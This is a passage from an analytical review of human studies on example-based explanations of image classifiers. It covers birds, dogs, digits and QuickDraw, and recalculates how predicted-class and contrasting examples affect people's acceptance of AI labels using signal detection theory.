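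*EUCA* reports the difference between the two kinds but leaves out the condition that the network had failed. It reports that people who saw "similar examples" felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. It also presents exposing the AI's limitations as the reason for the weaker result, where the researchers wrote "possibly". The new names add to the confusion. Normative examples in QuickDraw were drawings of the same object, but a player's odd-looking avocado may look more like a pear than like most other avocados. The "similar examples" would then be less similar to the drawing than the "counterfactual" ones.

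Microsoft cites the study as one of two references for its design guidance on showing examples. The guidance lists several benefits of examples, including building trust and letting users predict the system's behaviour and deal with its mistakes. It doesn't distinguish normative from comparative examples. The study partly supports the claim about trust, because perceived capability rose in one situation with one kind of example. It doesn't support the claim about prediction, because it measured how well people felt they understood the network, not whether they could predict what it would do.

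The guidance may even lead designers away from the display that did best. It advises them to define a measure of similarity and retrieve the past examples most similar to the user's input, without regard to class. In the notation used earlier, this is

$$E_{\text{sim}}(x) = \mathrm{NN}_k(x, D)$$

where $D$ is the whole training set. When the network recognises an avocado, the nearest drawings will probably be avocados too. When it mistakes the avocado for a pear, many of the nearest drawings in its representation are likely to be pears. A designer who followed the advice would then be showing mostly comparative examples after failures, although the picture that Microsoft uses to illustrate the guidance shows drawings of avocados.

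## Which kind makes people more willing to accept the AI's label?

Examples from the predicted class generally make people more willing to accept the AI's label, including when it is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that overlapping groups of researchers presented between 2021 and 2025, using photographs of birds and dogs. Participants had to decide whether the AI's label was correct and, unlike QuickDraw's players, usually didn't know the right answer.

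### Labels with and without look-alikes

Some of the PCNN researchers had seen people accept too many wrong labels in an earlier study. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) paid people online to judge bird labels and admitted only those who got all five screening questions right. About 60 people saw each kind of display, and each person judged 30 labels from pools in which half the labels were wrong.

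Everyone saw a photograph, the AI's label and its confidence, and one group saw nothing else. Another group also saw up to five training pictures of the predicted species, taken from the photograph's nearest neighbours. For a third group, the system chose five pictures of the predicted species by comparing small patches of the images, and drew boxes around the matching patches.

| Display | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | Correct decisions |
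|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 41.22% | 89.87% | 65.50% |
| Nearest pictures of the predicted species | 33.22% | about 96% | 64.75% |
| Pictures of the predicted species with matching patches boxed | 53.45% | 85.99% | 69.72% |

People who saw the nearest pictures accepted more labels of both sorts than people who saw no examples, so their overall score was about the same. (The 96% is not a published figure but follows from the others.)

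These people accepted about 67% of the wrong labels. When introducing PCNN, Nguyen and colleagues give the figure as 81.5%, but that is the share of all labels that people accepted. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen report that this group rejected 18.47% of all the AI's labels. A group that accepted 81.5% of the wrong labels could not have scored 64.75%, because it would have needed to accept 111% of the right ones.

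The comparison with the group that saw no examples doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Each group judged a different classifier's labels on a different set of photographs, which could also affect how many labels people accepted. Everyone also saw six representative pictures of the predicted species just before each question, so the "no examples" group had seen typical members of the species, and the other groups saw further pictures.

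An older experiment, reported in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), avoids the first problem by using the same classifier and pool of images for every group. Each group had at least 30 people. On photographs of dogs, people who saw the three nearest pictures of the predicted breed made the right decision 57.20% of the time, compared with 61.71% for people who saw only the label and its confidence. On the 1,000 varied classes of ImageNet, many of them everyday objects, people did better with the nearest pictures (76.08%) than without them (72.44%).

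Two thirds of the images in that experiment had wrong labels, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to fool the classifier. Any display that made people more willing to accept a label would therefore have lowered their scores, which may be what happened with the dogs. Familiarity could explain why it didn't happen with everyday objects. People already know what a toaster looks like, so they can spot a wrong label on a picture of one without seeing contrasting examples, but few people know 120 breeds of dog that well.

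### Five classes instead of one

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether examples from several classes helped 60 lay users from their institution catch more of the AI's mistakes. They first posted their paper in August 2023 and posted the final version, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted, in August 2024.

The researchers selected 300 photographs that their best bird system labelled correctly and 300 that it labelled wrongly, and showed each person a random 30 of them. In one group, 33 people saw the five nearest neighbours from the predicted species. In the other, 27 people saw the nearest neighbour from each of the five most probable species. The researchers told both groups that they would "team up" with Sam the robot, and asked them to compare the photograph with the five pictures without getting help from the internet or other people.

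| | Five pictures of the predicted species | One picture of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| All labels accepted | 85.15% | 64.81% |
| Correct decisions | 54.55% | 64.58% |

People who saw examples of only the predicted species accepted nearly four in five of the AI's wrong labels, compared with about half for people who saw the mixed set. The mixed set also made people reject more of the right labels, about one in five instead of one in eleven. Both differences exceed three standard errors, so chance variation between individuals is unlikely to explain them.

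People also varied more in how they responded to the mixed set. Their accuracy on right labels had a standard deviation of 14.46 points, compared with 7.73 for people who saw one species. Nearly everyone who saw five pictures of one species accepted a right label, while the mixed set left some people doubtful.

Nguyen and colleagues reported a second experiment, with dog breeds, in slides for a 2025 talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Users made the right decision 63.55% of the time with examples from the predicted breed and 69.21% with examples from several probable breeds. This gain was a little over half as large as the one with birds. According to the slides, users again became significantly better at identifying the AI's errors. It is unclear from the overall scores whether they also rejected more correct labels, as the bird users did. The abstract of a December 2024 workshop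 version of the paper mentioned human studies on both birds and dogs but gave no figures.

### Why look-alikes persuade

In the slides, a user who sees five Caspian Terns beside the mislabeled Elegant Tern thinks, "They all look alike! Input must be a Caspian Tern."

Users are wrong to take the resemblance as confirmation of the label, because the system searched about 30 pictures of Caspian Terns for the five most like the photograph and was likely to find similar ones whether or not the label was right. The classifier's mistake and the choice of pictures also have a common cause. The classifier called the bird a Caspian Tern because its representation of the photograph resembled its representations of Caspian Terns, and the display uses the same kind of representation to pick the examples. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen similarly suggest that their own results arose because nearest neighbours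 look like the photograph by design, even when the prediction is wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a resemblance should count. If $R$ stands for "the examples look like the photograph", then

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid R)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid R)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(R \mid \text{right})}{P(R \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose half the labels are right, and the examples look like the photograph for 95% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones. A resemblance is then only about 1.2 times as likely when the label is right, so seeing one should raise a person's confidence in the label only from 50% to 54%. Suppose the person can also see competing species, and the predicted species looks like the best match for 80% of right labels but only 40% of wrong ones. Finding that it is the best match should raise confidence to 67%, and finding that it isn't should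 lower it to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a person needs to see the other species to learn much from a resemblance.

A computer program can also make mistakes when it relies on similarity to the nearest example. Nguyen and colleagues took the species that a classifier rated most probable for each photograph and had a program choose the one whose nearest picture was most similar to the photograph in the classifier's representation. The program chose the right species for 60.20% of photographs, compared with 85.83% for the classifier alone.

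Showing examples only from the predicted class can also hide how close the decision was. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the classifier gave a Pine Warbler a 49% probability of being a Yellow-throated Vireo and 48% of being a Pine Warbler. A user shown five vireos couldn't tell that the correct species was a close second. A mixed set would have included a Pine Warbler too.

In another trial, from the 2022 study, the AI mislabelled a Sayornis, a type of small flycatcher, as an Olive-sided Flycatcher. All four people who saw the nearest pictures of Olive-sided Flycatchers accepted the label, and all three who saw the boxed pictures rejected it. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen point out that the boxed pictures were more varied and offered more evidence against the label, although they came from the same wrong species.

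Seven people are too few to settle much, and variety alone seems to have made little difference. Another group saw the same kind of pictures without the boxes and scored 65.72%, barely above the 64.75% for ordinary nearest neighbours. With the boxes, people scored 69.72%. The researchers suspect that people lost confidence in the AI when boxes fell on uninformative parts of the picture, such as the background. People who saw boxed pictures of a single species rejected more wrong labels than people who saw no examples, so predicted-class examples do not always make people more accepting.

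### What else differed between the bird displays

Some of the extra rejections in the PCNN experiment could have come from showing one picture of the predicted species instead of five, rather than from the contrast. Someone who sees only one Caspian Tern, photographed from another angle or in different light, may mistake ordinary variation for a sign that the label is wrong. Adding a group that saw one picture of the predicted species and no other examples would have separated the two effects.

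The mixed display also gave the names of four other species. A layperson who learns that Elegant, Least, Forster's and Arctic Terns exist has a reason to hesitate before comparing any pictures. The experiment had no group that saw only a list of the five most probable names, so the results don't show whether the comparative examples led to any rejections that the names alone would not have.

It also had no group without examples, so it can't show how much of the gap arose because the predicted-class pictures reassured people and how much because the mixed pictures warned them. The 2022 study suggests that reassurance played some part, since people there rejected fewer wrong labels with nearest neighbours than without. But its results can't serve as the missing baseline, because it used different people, photographs and labels.

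People who saw predicted-class examples in the PCNN experiment rejected only 22.28% of wrong labels, whereas people who saw a similar display in the 2022 study rejected 33.22%. The earlier participants had passed a screening test, were paid, and saw six representative pictures before each question, and any of these differences might have helped them. The mixed display's overall score of 64.58% is about what they achieved with nearest neighbours or with no examples. The ten-point gain may therefore be partly due to the low score it was measured against, and screened users might gain less.

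Nguyen and colleagues encouraged their volunteers to take the task seriously, but did not screen them or filter out careless answers. Carelessness would probably add noise to both groups. It could also bias the comparison, because a user who glances at five identical-looking birds will tend to say yes, while one who glances at five different birds may not. The researchers also kept only the people who finished all 30 trials. If the mixed display put off more of the impatient users, those who remained in that group would have been more careful on average.

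The paper gives the group sizes as 33 and 27 in the main text but 35 and 25 in the appendix. The main text's figures are correct, because the appendix counts 990 answers for the predicted-class display and 810 for the mixed one, which at 30 answers per person makes 33 and 27 people. The discrepancy has little effect on the findings.

It is less clear what users knew about the AI's confidence. According to the appendix, the researchers did not display "the confidence scores for the classes", to avoid bias. But its screenshots show Sam guessing Painted Bunting "with 10% confidence" and Tropical Kingbird with 100%. Perhaps the researchers left out only the scores for the other classes. Since the screenshots for both displays include the number, it can't easily explain the gap between the groups. It did give people a way to judge a label without studying the pictures, which can work well. In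 the 2021 experiment with dogs, a simple rule that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence would have been right for 81.14% of ordinary photographs. People who saw the confidence scores did worse than the rule, with or without heatmaps to explain the label.

The tern example makes it unclear which mistakes people were judging. According to the paper, the wrong labels came from the combined system, in which a second network compares the photograph with examples and adjusts the classifier's ranking. But the slides show the combined system correcting this photograph's label from "Caspian Tern" to "Elegant Tern", so it would not have qualified as one of the 300 mistakes, even though the paper uses it with the wrong label to illustrate the experiment. Either the illustration wasn't an actual trial or some trials used the original classifier's labels.

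This could affect how far the results generalise. If the labels came from the combined system, people were judging mistakes that a network trained to spot mismatched pictures had missed. Such mistakes may be unusually convincing, and people might catch more of an ordinary classifier's errors with either display.

### Judging one label or choosing among several

The mixed display shows five possible answers, but users judge only one of them. A user can correctly reject "Caspian Tern" without any idea what the bird is, or while wrongly believing it is an Arctic Tern. The 49.31% therefore measures how often people noticed a mistake, not how often they could have corrected it.

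Nguyen and colleagues call this yes/no question a "distinction" task, a term they credit to Kim and colleagues (2022). Kim and colleagues used it for a harder task, in which people saw explanations for four possible labels and had to choose the right one. What the bird users did is closer to Kim and colleagues' "agreement" task, in which people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct.

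Kim and colleagues tested heatmaps and other visual explanations, not whole examples from competing classes. In the agreement task, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the distinction task, where people could compare alternatives, they chose the right label only about 40% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Seeing several explained options may make people less willing to accept the AI's answer without making them very good at finding a better one.

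The bird experiment could have tested this by asking people who said no to point to the picture that matched best. Without such a question, it isn't clear whether the mixed set helped people recognise the true species or just made the AI's choice look less certain.

### Newer evidence

The bird experiment does not appear to have been independently replicated in 2025 or 2026. All the bird and dog experiments described here used ResNets, which date from the mid-2010s. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may look different, but a display that searches the predicted class for look-alikes would still find them.

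In the closest recent study, Ford and Keane (2025) had 98 non-experts judge an AI's labels for handwritten Kannada characters. The experiment varied which pictures people saw but did not test a mixture of probable classes. People who saw pictures typical of the predicted class identified significantly more of the AI's errors than people who saw ordinary nearest neighbours. They also decided faster and still agreed appropriately with correct labels. At least for these characters, seeing examples from the predicted class alone could make people less willing to accept wrong labels.

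## Does contrast improve judgement or only raise doubt?

In the bird experiment, people who saw pictures of five species rejected more of the AI's wrong labels than people who saw only the predicted species, but they also rejected more of its correct labels. The published rates suggest that contrast both helped people tell correct labels from wrong ones and made them more doubtful overall, though the evidence that it raised doubt is much stronger.

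Nguyen and colleagues published the rates but did not separate the two effects. The figures below for sensitivity, criterion, break-even points and costs in the bird experiment are recalculated from those rates.

### Telling judgement and doubt apart

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate better judgement from greater doubt. Suppose a person compares a photograph with some examples and forms an impression of how well the label fits. Right labels tend to produce stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two overlap. An unusual Caspian Tern may seem to fit its label badly, and an Elegant Tern may seem to fit the label "Caspian Tern" well. The person accepts the label if the impression is stronger than some threshold.

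The simplest version of the theory assumes that impressions of right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. If it is zero, the person can't tell right labels from wrong ones. The criterion, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. Someone with a negative criterion accepts even labels that seem to fit rather badly, while someone with a positive criterion accepts only those that seem to fit well. A person who becomes more doubtful moves the threshold up without moving the curves.

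An accepted right label counts as a "hit" and an accepted wrong label as a "false alarm". Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same scheme to study how people respond to AI advice. If $a_R$ and $a_W$ are again the shares of right and wrong labels that people accept, then

$$d' = z(a_R) - z(a_W), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(a_R) + z(a_W)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. For people who saw only the predicted species, $z(0.9099)$ is 1.34 and $z(0.7772)$ is 0.76. Their sensitivity was therefore 1.34 − 0.76 = 0.58, and their criterion was minus half of 2.10, or −1.05.

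| | Five pictures of the predicted species | One picture of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 77.72% | 50.69% |
| Sensitivity (recalculated) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Criterion (recalculated) | −1.05 | −0.43 |

People who saw five species were better at telling right labels from wrong ones. They were also more reluctant to accept any label, though they still leaned towards accepting. When a test has equal numbers of right and wrong labels, people make the most correct decisions with a criterion of zero, which means leaning neither way.

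The change in criterion is more certain than the change in sensitivity. The criterion changed by 0.63, with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Sensitivity rose by 0.24, with a standard error of 0.14. If contrast had no effect on sensitivity, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in twelve. These standard errors are rough estimates based on the number of answers behind each rate. They are probably too small, because they treat all the answers as independent even though each person gave 30.

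The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Nguyen and colleagues report that people accepted 85.15% of labels when shown the predicted species and 64.81% when shown five species, but the rates in the table imply about 84% and 65%. Using the reported totals instead reduces the gain in sensitivity to about 0.19.

### How much of the ten-point gain came from better judgement?

Part of the ten-point gap in correct decisions arose because the two groups judged different mixes of labels. Wrong labels made up 525 of the 990 that the predicted-species group judged (53%) and 404 of the 810 that the other group judged (just under 50%). This lowered the predicted-species group's score, since its members did very badly on wrong labels. Recalculated for an even mix, the scores are 56.6% and 64.5%, a gap of about 8 points.

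Greater doubt accounts for 4 to 5 of those 8 points and better judgement for the other 3 to 4, depending on which change is counted first. People who saw only the predicted species would have scored 60.4% with their own sensitivity of 0.58 and the other group's criterion, and 59.4% with their own criterion and the other group's sensitivity.

A designer might therefore get much of the benefit without contrasting pictures. People who saw only the predicted species would have scored about 61% with a sensitivity of 0.58 and a criterion of zero. Telling them that half the labels were wrong might have moved them part of the way to that score. To score higher than 61%, they would have needed better evidence, which pictures of the other species may have provided.

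An interface can also change people's criterion without noticeably changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether 16 words contained a given theme. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there than people without AI help, but neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Letting people explore alternative interpretations alongside the recommendation did not restore the stricter criterion. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as those without AI help. This suggests that contrast may not fully offset the influence of a recommendation people can already see, although the alternatives in this study were not labelled examples.

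### What happens when the AI is usually right?

About half the labels in the bird experiment were wrong, but the AI system that produced them correctly labelled 88.59% of ordinary test photographs. If people accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as in the experiment, the results for 1,000 ordinary labels would be as follows.

| Approach (recalculated) | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | Correct decisions |
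|---|---|---|---|
| Show five pictures of the predicted species | 80 | 89 | 83% |
| Show one picture of each of five species | 179 | 58 | 76% |
| Accept every label | 0 | 114 | 88.6% |
| Reject every label | 886 | 0 | 11.4% |

Contrast goes from about 8 points better to about 7 points worse because the AI makes far fewer mistakes. Contrast still helps users catch more of those mistakes, but it also leads them to doubt correct labels, which are now far more common.

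The break-even point follows from how much contrast changes each rate. It raises the share of wrong labels that people reject by 27.03 points and lowers the share of right labels that they accept by 11.21 points. If $p$ is the AI's accuracy, the two displays give equally many correct decisions when

$$11.21\,p = 27.03\,(1 - p)$$

which makes $p$ about 71%. Contrast gives more correct decisions when the AI is less accurate than this, and predicted-class examples give more when it is more accurate.

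However, above roughly the same 71% accuracy, accepting every label beats both displays. On these figures, predicted-class examples are almost never the best choice if all that matters is the number of correct decisions. Contrast is best when the AI is right between about 39% and 71% of the time. Below 39%, people would do better to reject every label.

Adjusting people's level of doubt would help little when 88.59% of labels are right. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.82 and the best possible criterion would accept nearly every label and be less than a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than someone who accepted them all. The odds that a label is right are nearly eight to one before the person looks at any examples, and an impression this unreliable is rarely strong enough to outweigh them. Contrast would have to improve people's judgement much more to make checking every label worthwhile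 on accuracy alone.

### When the two mistakes have different costs

Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but they often aren't. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) gives the example of a company that makes an AI assistant for doctors. The company may worry more about doctors accepting wrong advice, for which it could be liable, than about them ignoring good advice. In signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how often each kind of case occurs.

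At 88.59% accuracy, showing five species instead of one leads people to reject about 99 more right labels per 1,000 but to accept about 31 fewer wrong ones. Contrast is therefore worth having only if a wrongly accepted label costs more than about 3.2 times as much as a wrongly rejected one. More generally, if $k$ is the ratio of the two costs, contrast is cheaper than predicted-class examples when

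$$k > \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{11.21}{27.03}$$

If accepting a wrong label is more than about 12 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, rejecting everything does the least harm, because even with contrast people accept about half the wrong labels. If it is less than about 3 times as harmful, accepting everything does the least harm. Contrast therefore makes sense for mistakes that are serious but not disastrous. A birdwatcher who records the wrong species may have little reason to prefer it, and someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is edible should not rely on either display.

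Contrast is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. At 95% accuracy, contrast would be the less harmful display only if wrongly accepting a label did at least about 8 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. Above about 30 times, rejecting every label would do the least harm.

### Would people behave the same way if mistakes were rarer?

These recalculations pool each group's answers as if the group were one average person. Individuals had different thresholds, and pooling their answers usually makes their sensitivity look lower than it is. The people who saw five species varied more, so the calculation may understate their sensitivity more than the other group's.

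A bigger assumption is that people would accept the same shares of right and wrong labels if the AI were right 88.59% of the time instead of about half the time. Research on visual search gives reason to doubt this. People miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in baggage scans, when the targets are rare, and the mistakes of a mostly accurate AI are rare targets for someone checking its labels. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. This happens mainly because people become less willing to report a target (their criterion shifts), not because they become worse at telling targets from non-targets (their sensitivity).

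According to Caruso and colleagues, earlier studies mostly found a stronger effect when people learned after each case whether they had been right. In some experiments without such feedback, people did the opposite and sorted more borderline items into the rare category. A birdwatcher who never learns the right answers might therefore start to see mistakes that aren't there.

*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how people comply with automated advice, summarises earlier research as showing that people depend more on a system as it becomes more reliable, though not as much as they should. If users of the bird AI did this, they would reject fewer correct labels with either display. The recalculated 76% for contrast would then be too low, but users would also catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than the table suggests.

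### Showing contrast only on doubtful cases

An interface could show competing classes only when the AI's label is reasonably likely to be wrong. Suppose 80% of the bird system's labels were high-confidence, of which 96% were right, and 20% were low-confidence, of which 59% were right. Its overall accuracy would still be 88.6%. If the interface accepted the high-confidence labels automatically and showed people five species for the rest, and people behaved as in the experiment, 90.3% of the final decisions would be correct. Using predicted-class examples for the low-confidence labels would give 89.4%. The division is invented, and people may do worse on cases that the AI finds hard, but it shows how selective contrast could produce more correct decisions than either accepting every label or showing contrast every time.

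Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested a similar idea with highlighted text instead of example pictures. In two of their tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. The AI highlighted words that supported its answer and, when it was less confident, also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. On the reviews where the AI was less confident, people who saw both kinds of highlights agreed with it less often than people who saw only the supporting words. Overall, though, they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing both sides made people more suspicious without necessarily helping them decide correctly.

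Bansal and colleagues may have defined "doubtful" too broadly. Their definition covered the less confident half of the reviews, including some on which the AI was almost 89% confident. The AI was right on 18 of those 25 reviews (72%), just above the recalculated break-even point for birds. If people responded to the highlighted words as the bird users did to contrasting pictures, there would have been no gain. The researchers left the choice of a better cut-off to later work.

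In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the 191 questions on which an AI was least confident, from tests of knowledge, reasoning and deception detection, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% without help and 37.7% for the AI alone. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had right, where people gained 17.4 points. They gained 5.3 points on the questions it had wrong, which was not statistically significant. People shown both answers therefore still benefited when the AI was right, but the help didn't clearly improve their ability to catch its mistakes. Because the study compared them with people who had no help, it doesn't show what the second answer added to the first.

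Xu and colleagues also found that the AI's confidence was often about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. An interface that shows contrasting examples only when such confidence scores are low will show them for many correct labels and omit them for many wrong ones.

### Timing contrast to the user's trust

An interface could instead respond to how much the user trusts the AI. Raising doubt is most useful for people who accept the AI's answers too readily, and not everyone does. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first answer differed from the AI's adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The same formulas give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63. These people were more cautious than either group of bird users, partly because the calculation leaves out cases where they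 already agreed with the AI. More doubt would probably have made their decisions worse, since the AI was right 77% of the time.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested contrast that was timed according to users' trust in the AI, in experiments they first posted in 2025. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Trust affected how participants used the advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

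One group of participants never saw counter-explanations, which give one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. A second group always saw them, and a third saw them only after rating their trust above 8. When trust was high and the participant had initially disagreed with the AI, the third approach reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. Over-reliance and under-reliance combined also fell by 19–36%, so participants did not just replace one kind of mistake with the other. This is better evidence of improved judgement than a fall in over-reliance alone.

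Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the AI overstated its confidence, high-trust participants who always saw them did worse than those who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may stop examining counter-explanations closely if they appear in every case.

They also tested timed explanations with a real language model. Participants saw supporting reasons when their trust was low and counter-explanations, if the model had produced any, when their trust was high. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

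However, counter-explanations are written arguments, and comparative examples might not have the same effect. Contrast may not be the main reason the counter-explanations worked, either. In another experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason reduced over-reliance among high-trust participants just by making them wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer. Pictures of competing species might also work partly by making people slow down, which a pause could do without suggesting wrong answers.

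The simulated AI was right only 64–71% of the time, so these experiments provide little evidence about an AI that is right nearly 90% of the time. An interface would also need a measure of its users' trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier answers, and none reliably identified when it was very high or very low. Without a better method, the interface would have to keep asking users, as the experimenters did after every problem.

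## Which kind helps people understand the AI's mistakes?

Normative examples can make people feel that they understand an AI and lead them to judge its errors less harshly. These experiments don't show whether normative or comparative examples better help people predict errors, because none compared the two on a prediction task. The most promising results on predicting or catching errors come from examples chosen without regard to class.

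### Three kinds of understanding

Suppose a network labels a handwritten 6 as a 0. A person may feel that they understand why, judge the error reasonable because the 6 has a short tail, or be able to predict which other 6s the network will misread. Any one of these can occur without the others. For example, if the network actually relies on the roundness of the loop, someone who blames the short tail will find the error reasonable but predict the wrong failures.

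The studies measured different things. QuickDraw's players reported feeling that they understood the AI. In experiments on digits, people rated how correct the AI's wrong labels were, which is close to judging whether the errors were reasonable. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could predict a classifier's labels. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) recorded when people overrode an AI's answer. To override an answer, a person has to spot an error in the current case but does not have to predict the next one.

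Researchers call predicting an AI's output "forward simulation". *Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines it as estimating the AI's label from the case and any explanation that comes with it. Let $\check{y}$ be the label that a person expects from the AI and $u$ the person's own answer. The person expects a mistake when

$$\check{y} \neq u$$

People can therefore predict the AI's label without foreseeing its mistake. Someone who also misreads the 6 as a 0 will correctly predict that the AI will label it "0" and expect no error.

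### Digits that seemed less wrong

In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), Ford, Kenny and Keane ran two experiments with a total of 349 people, using a neural network that reads handwritten digits. People who saw similar past examples beside the network's labels rated its misclassifications as more correct than people who saw no examples did.

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) reported the same effect. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) says that people who saw examples in those studies still recognised the errors as errors, and that their ratings of correct labels did not change. The 2020 and 2021 papers share three authors, a task and a main finding, and may report some of the same experiments, so it is safer to treat them as one body of evidence.

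The examples came from a "twin system", which pairs the network with a search for similar training pictures. The search multiplies the numbers in a picture's representation by the weights the network uses to classify it, so features that influence the answer more count for more. In their 2025 study, Ford and Keane state that this search picks pictures from the predicted class. If the network called a 6 a 0, people would see 0s. The digit experiments therefore compared normative examples, in the predicted-class sense, with no examples, and don't show what effect comparative examples, such as other 6s, would have had.

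The experiments also varied how often the network was wrong. Examples may make people judge a single error less harshly, but as the error rate rose above 4%, people rated the network as less correct, less reasonable and less trustworthy.

### A fair account or an excuse?

One interpretation is that the examples helped people see, correctly, that the error was understandable. Some handwritten 6s do look like 0s, and real 0s of the same shape are evidence that the network's answer wasn't absurd, and even some evidence that the writer meant a 0. The other interpretation is that the examples made people excuse the error. As with the Caspian Terns, the search will usually find look-alikes, so people would become more lenient however bad the mistake was.

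Another experiment shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 people 24 misclassified photographs, each with one similar training picture. In half the cases, boxes marked the matching parts of the two pictures. The network had labelled one photograph, of a pot pie decorated with lemons, as "lemon". The explanation showed a picture of a lemon with the pulp marked. People who rated the label as more correct after seeing this had a good reason, because the photograph did contain lemons.

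Kenny and colleagues acknowledge the ethical concern that highlighting could make wrong labels seem less wrong, but they think the effect arose because some pictures could plausibly have several labels. In one of the two sets of photographs, boxes raised the average rating of such ambiguous pictures from 2.83 to 3.04 out of 5. This is weak support for the fair-account reading because the result concerns four pictures that the researchers singled out after seeing the ratings, and it was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test. Every participant saw an example with every photograph, so the experiment tested the effect of the boxes and not of the examples.

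Ford and Keane's 2025 experiment with Kannada digits provides some evidence for the excuse reading. People who saw the nearest neighbours in the predicted class rated the network's errors as more correct than people who saw typical members of that class did (2.83 against 2.49 out of 5, or about 0.6 standard deviations). Both groups rated correct labels almost identically (4.35 and 4.33). Some of the leniency towards errors therefore came from showing look-alikes rather than typical members.

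However, the look-alikes may have been the more faithful explanation, because the twin system picks pictures that resemble the case in the features that influenced the network, while the other method picks ones that resemble the average member of the class. So an accurate explanation of why an AI made a mistake could make the mistake harder to notice.

How well examples help people understand an AI's mistakes probably depends on whether they can recognise the right answer themselves. In Ford and Keane's 2022 study, 96 English speakers judged labels for ordinary and Kannada digits, each shown with three nearest neighbours as examples. They identified 77% of the errors on ordinary digits but only 43% of those on Kannada digits. Yet they rated the explanations of errors as about equally helpful for the two scripts (3.49 and 3.71 out of 5). The examples can help explain a mistake to someone who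 can read the digit, but someone who can't may take them as proof that the label is right. Because every participant saw examples, the study can't show how many errors people would have caught without them.

Researchers could separate the two readings by asking other people beforehand how understandable each error is. Examples that give a fair account should make people more lenient mainly towards understandable errors, while examples that excuse errors should also make them more lenient towards absurd ones. Separate ratings for "correct" and "reasonable" would help too, since someone who understands an error might call it wrong but reasonable.

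### Predicting the classifier's answer

Glasgow and colleagues used a classifier that sorted photographs into baseball and everything else, mostly other sports. In the study, 149 people looked at three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they judged whether it was about baseball and predicted whether the classifier would label it as baseball, then saw the classifier's answer. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, which could belong to either class.

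| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours added from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The neighbours clearly helped, and the difference of 1.5 in the last block is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so a person who recognised them all and always expected it to be right would have scored 14. People with neighbours scored only slightly higher.

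The neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. This group classified 98.9% of the photographs correctly themselves in the first block, but only 93.4% with neighbours in the last block. The other group stayed at about 98%. According to the abstract of *Won't you see my neighbor?*, accuracy fell particularly when the neighbours included pictures from the wrong class.

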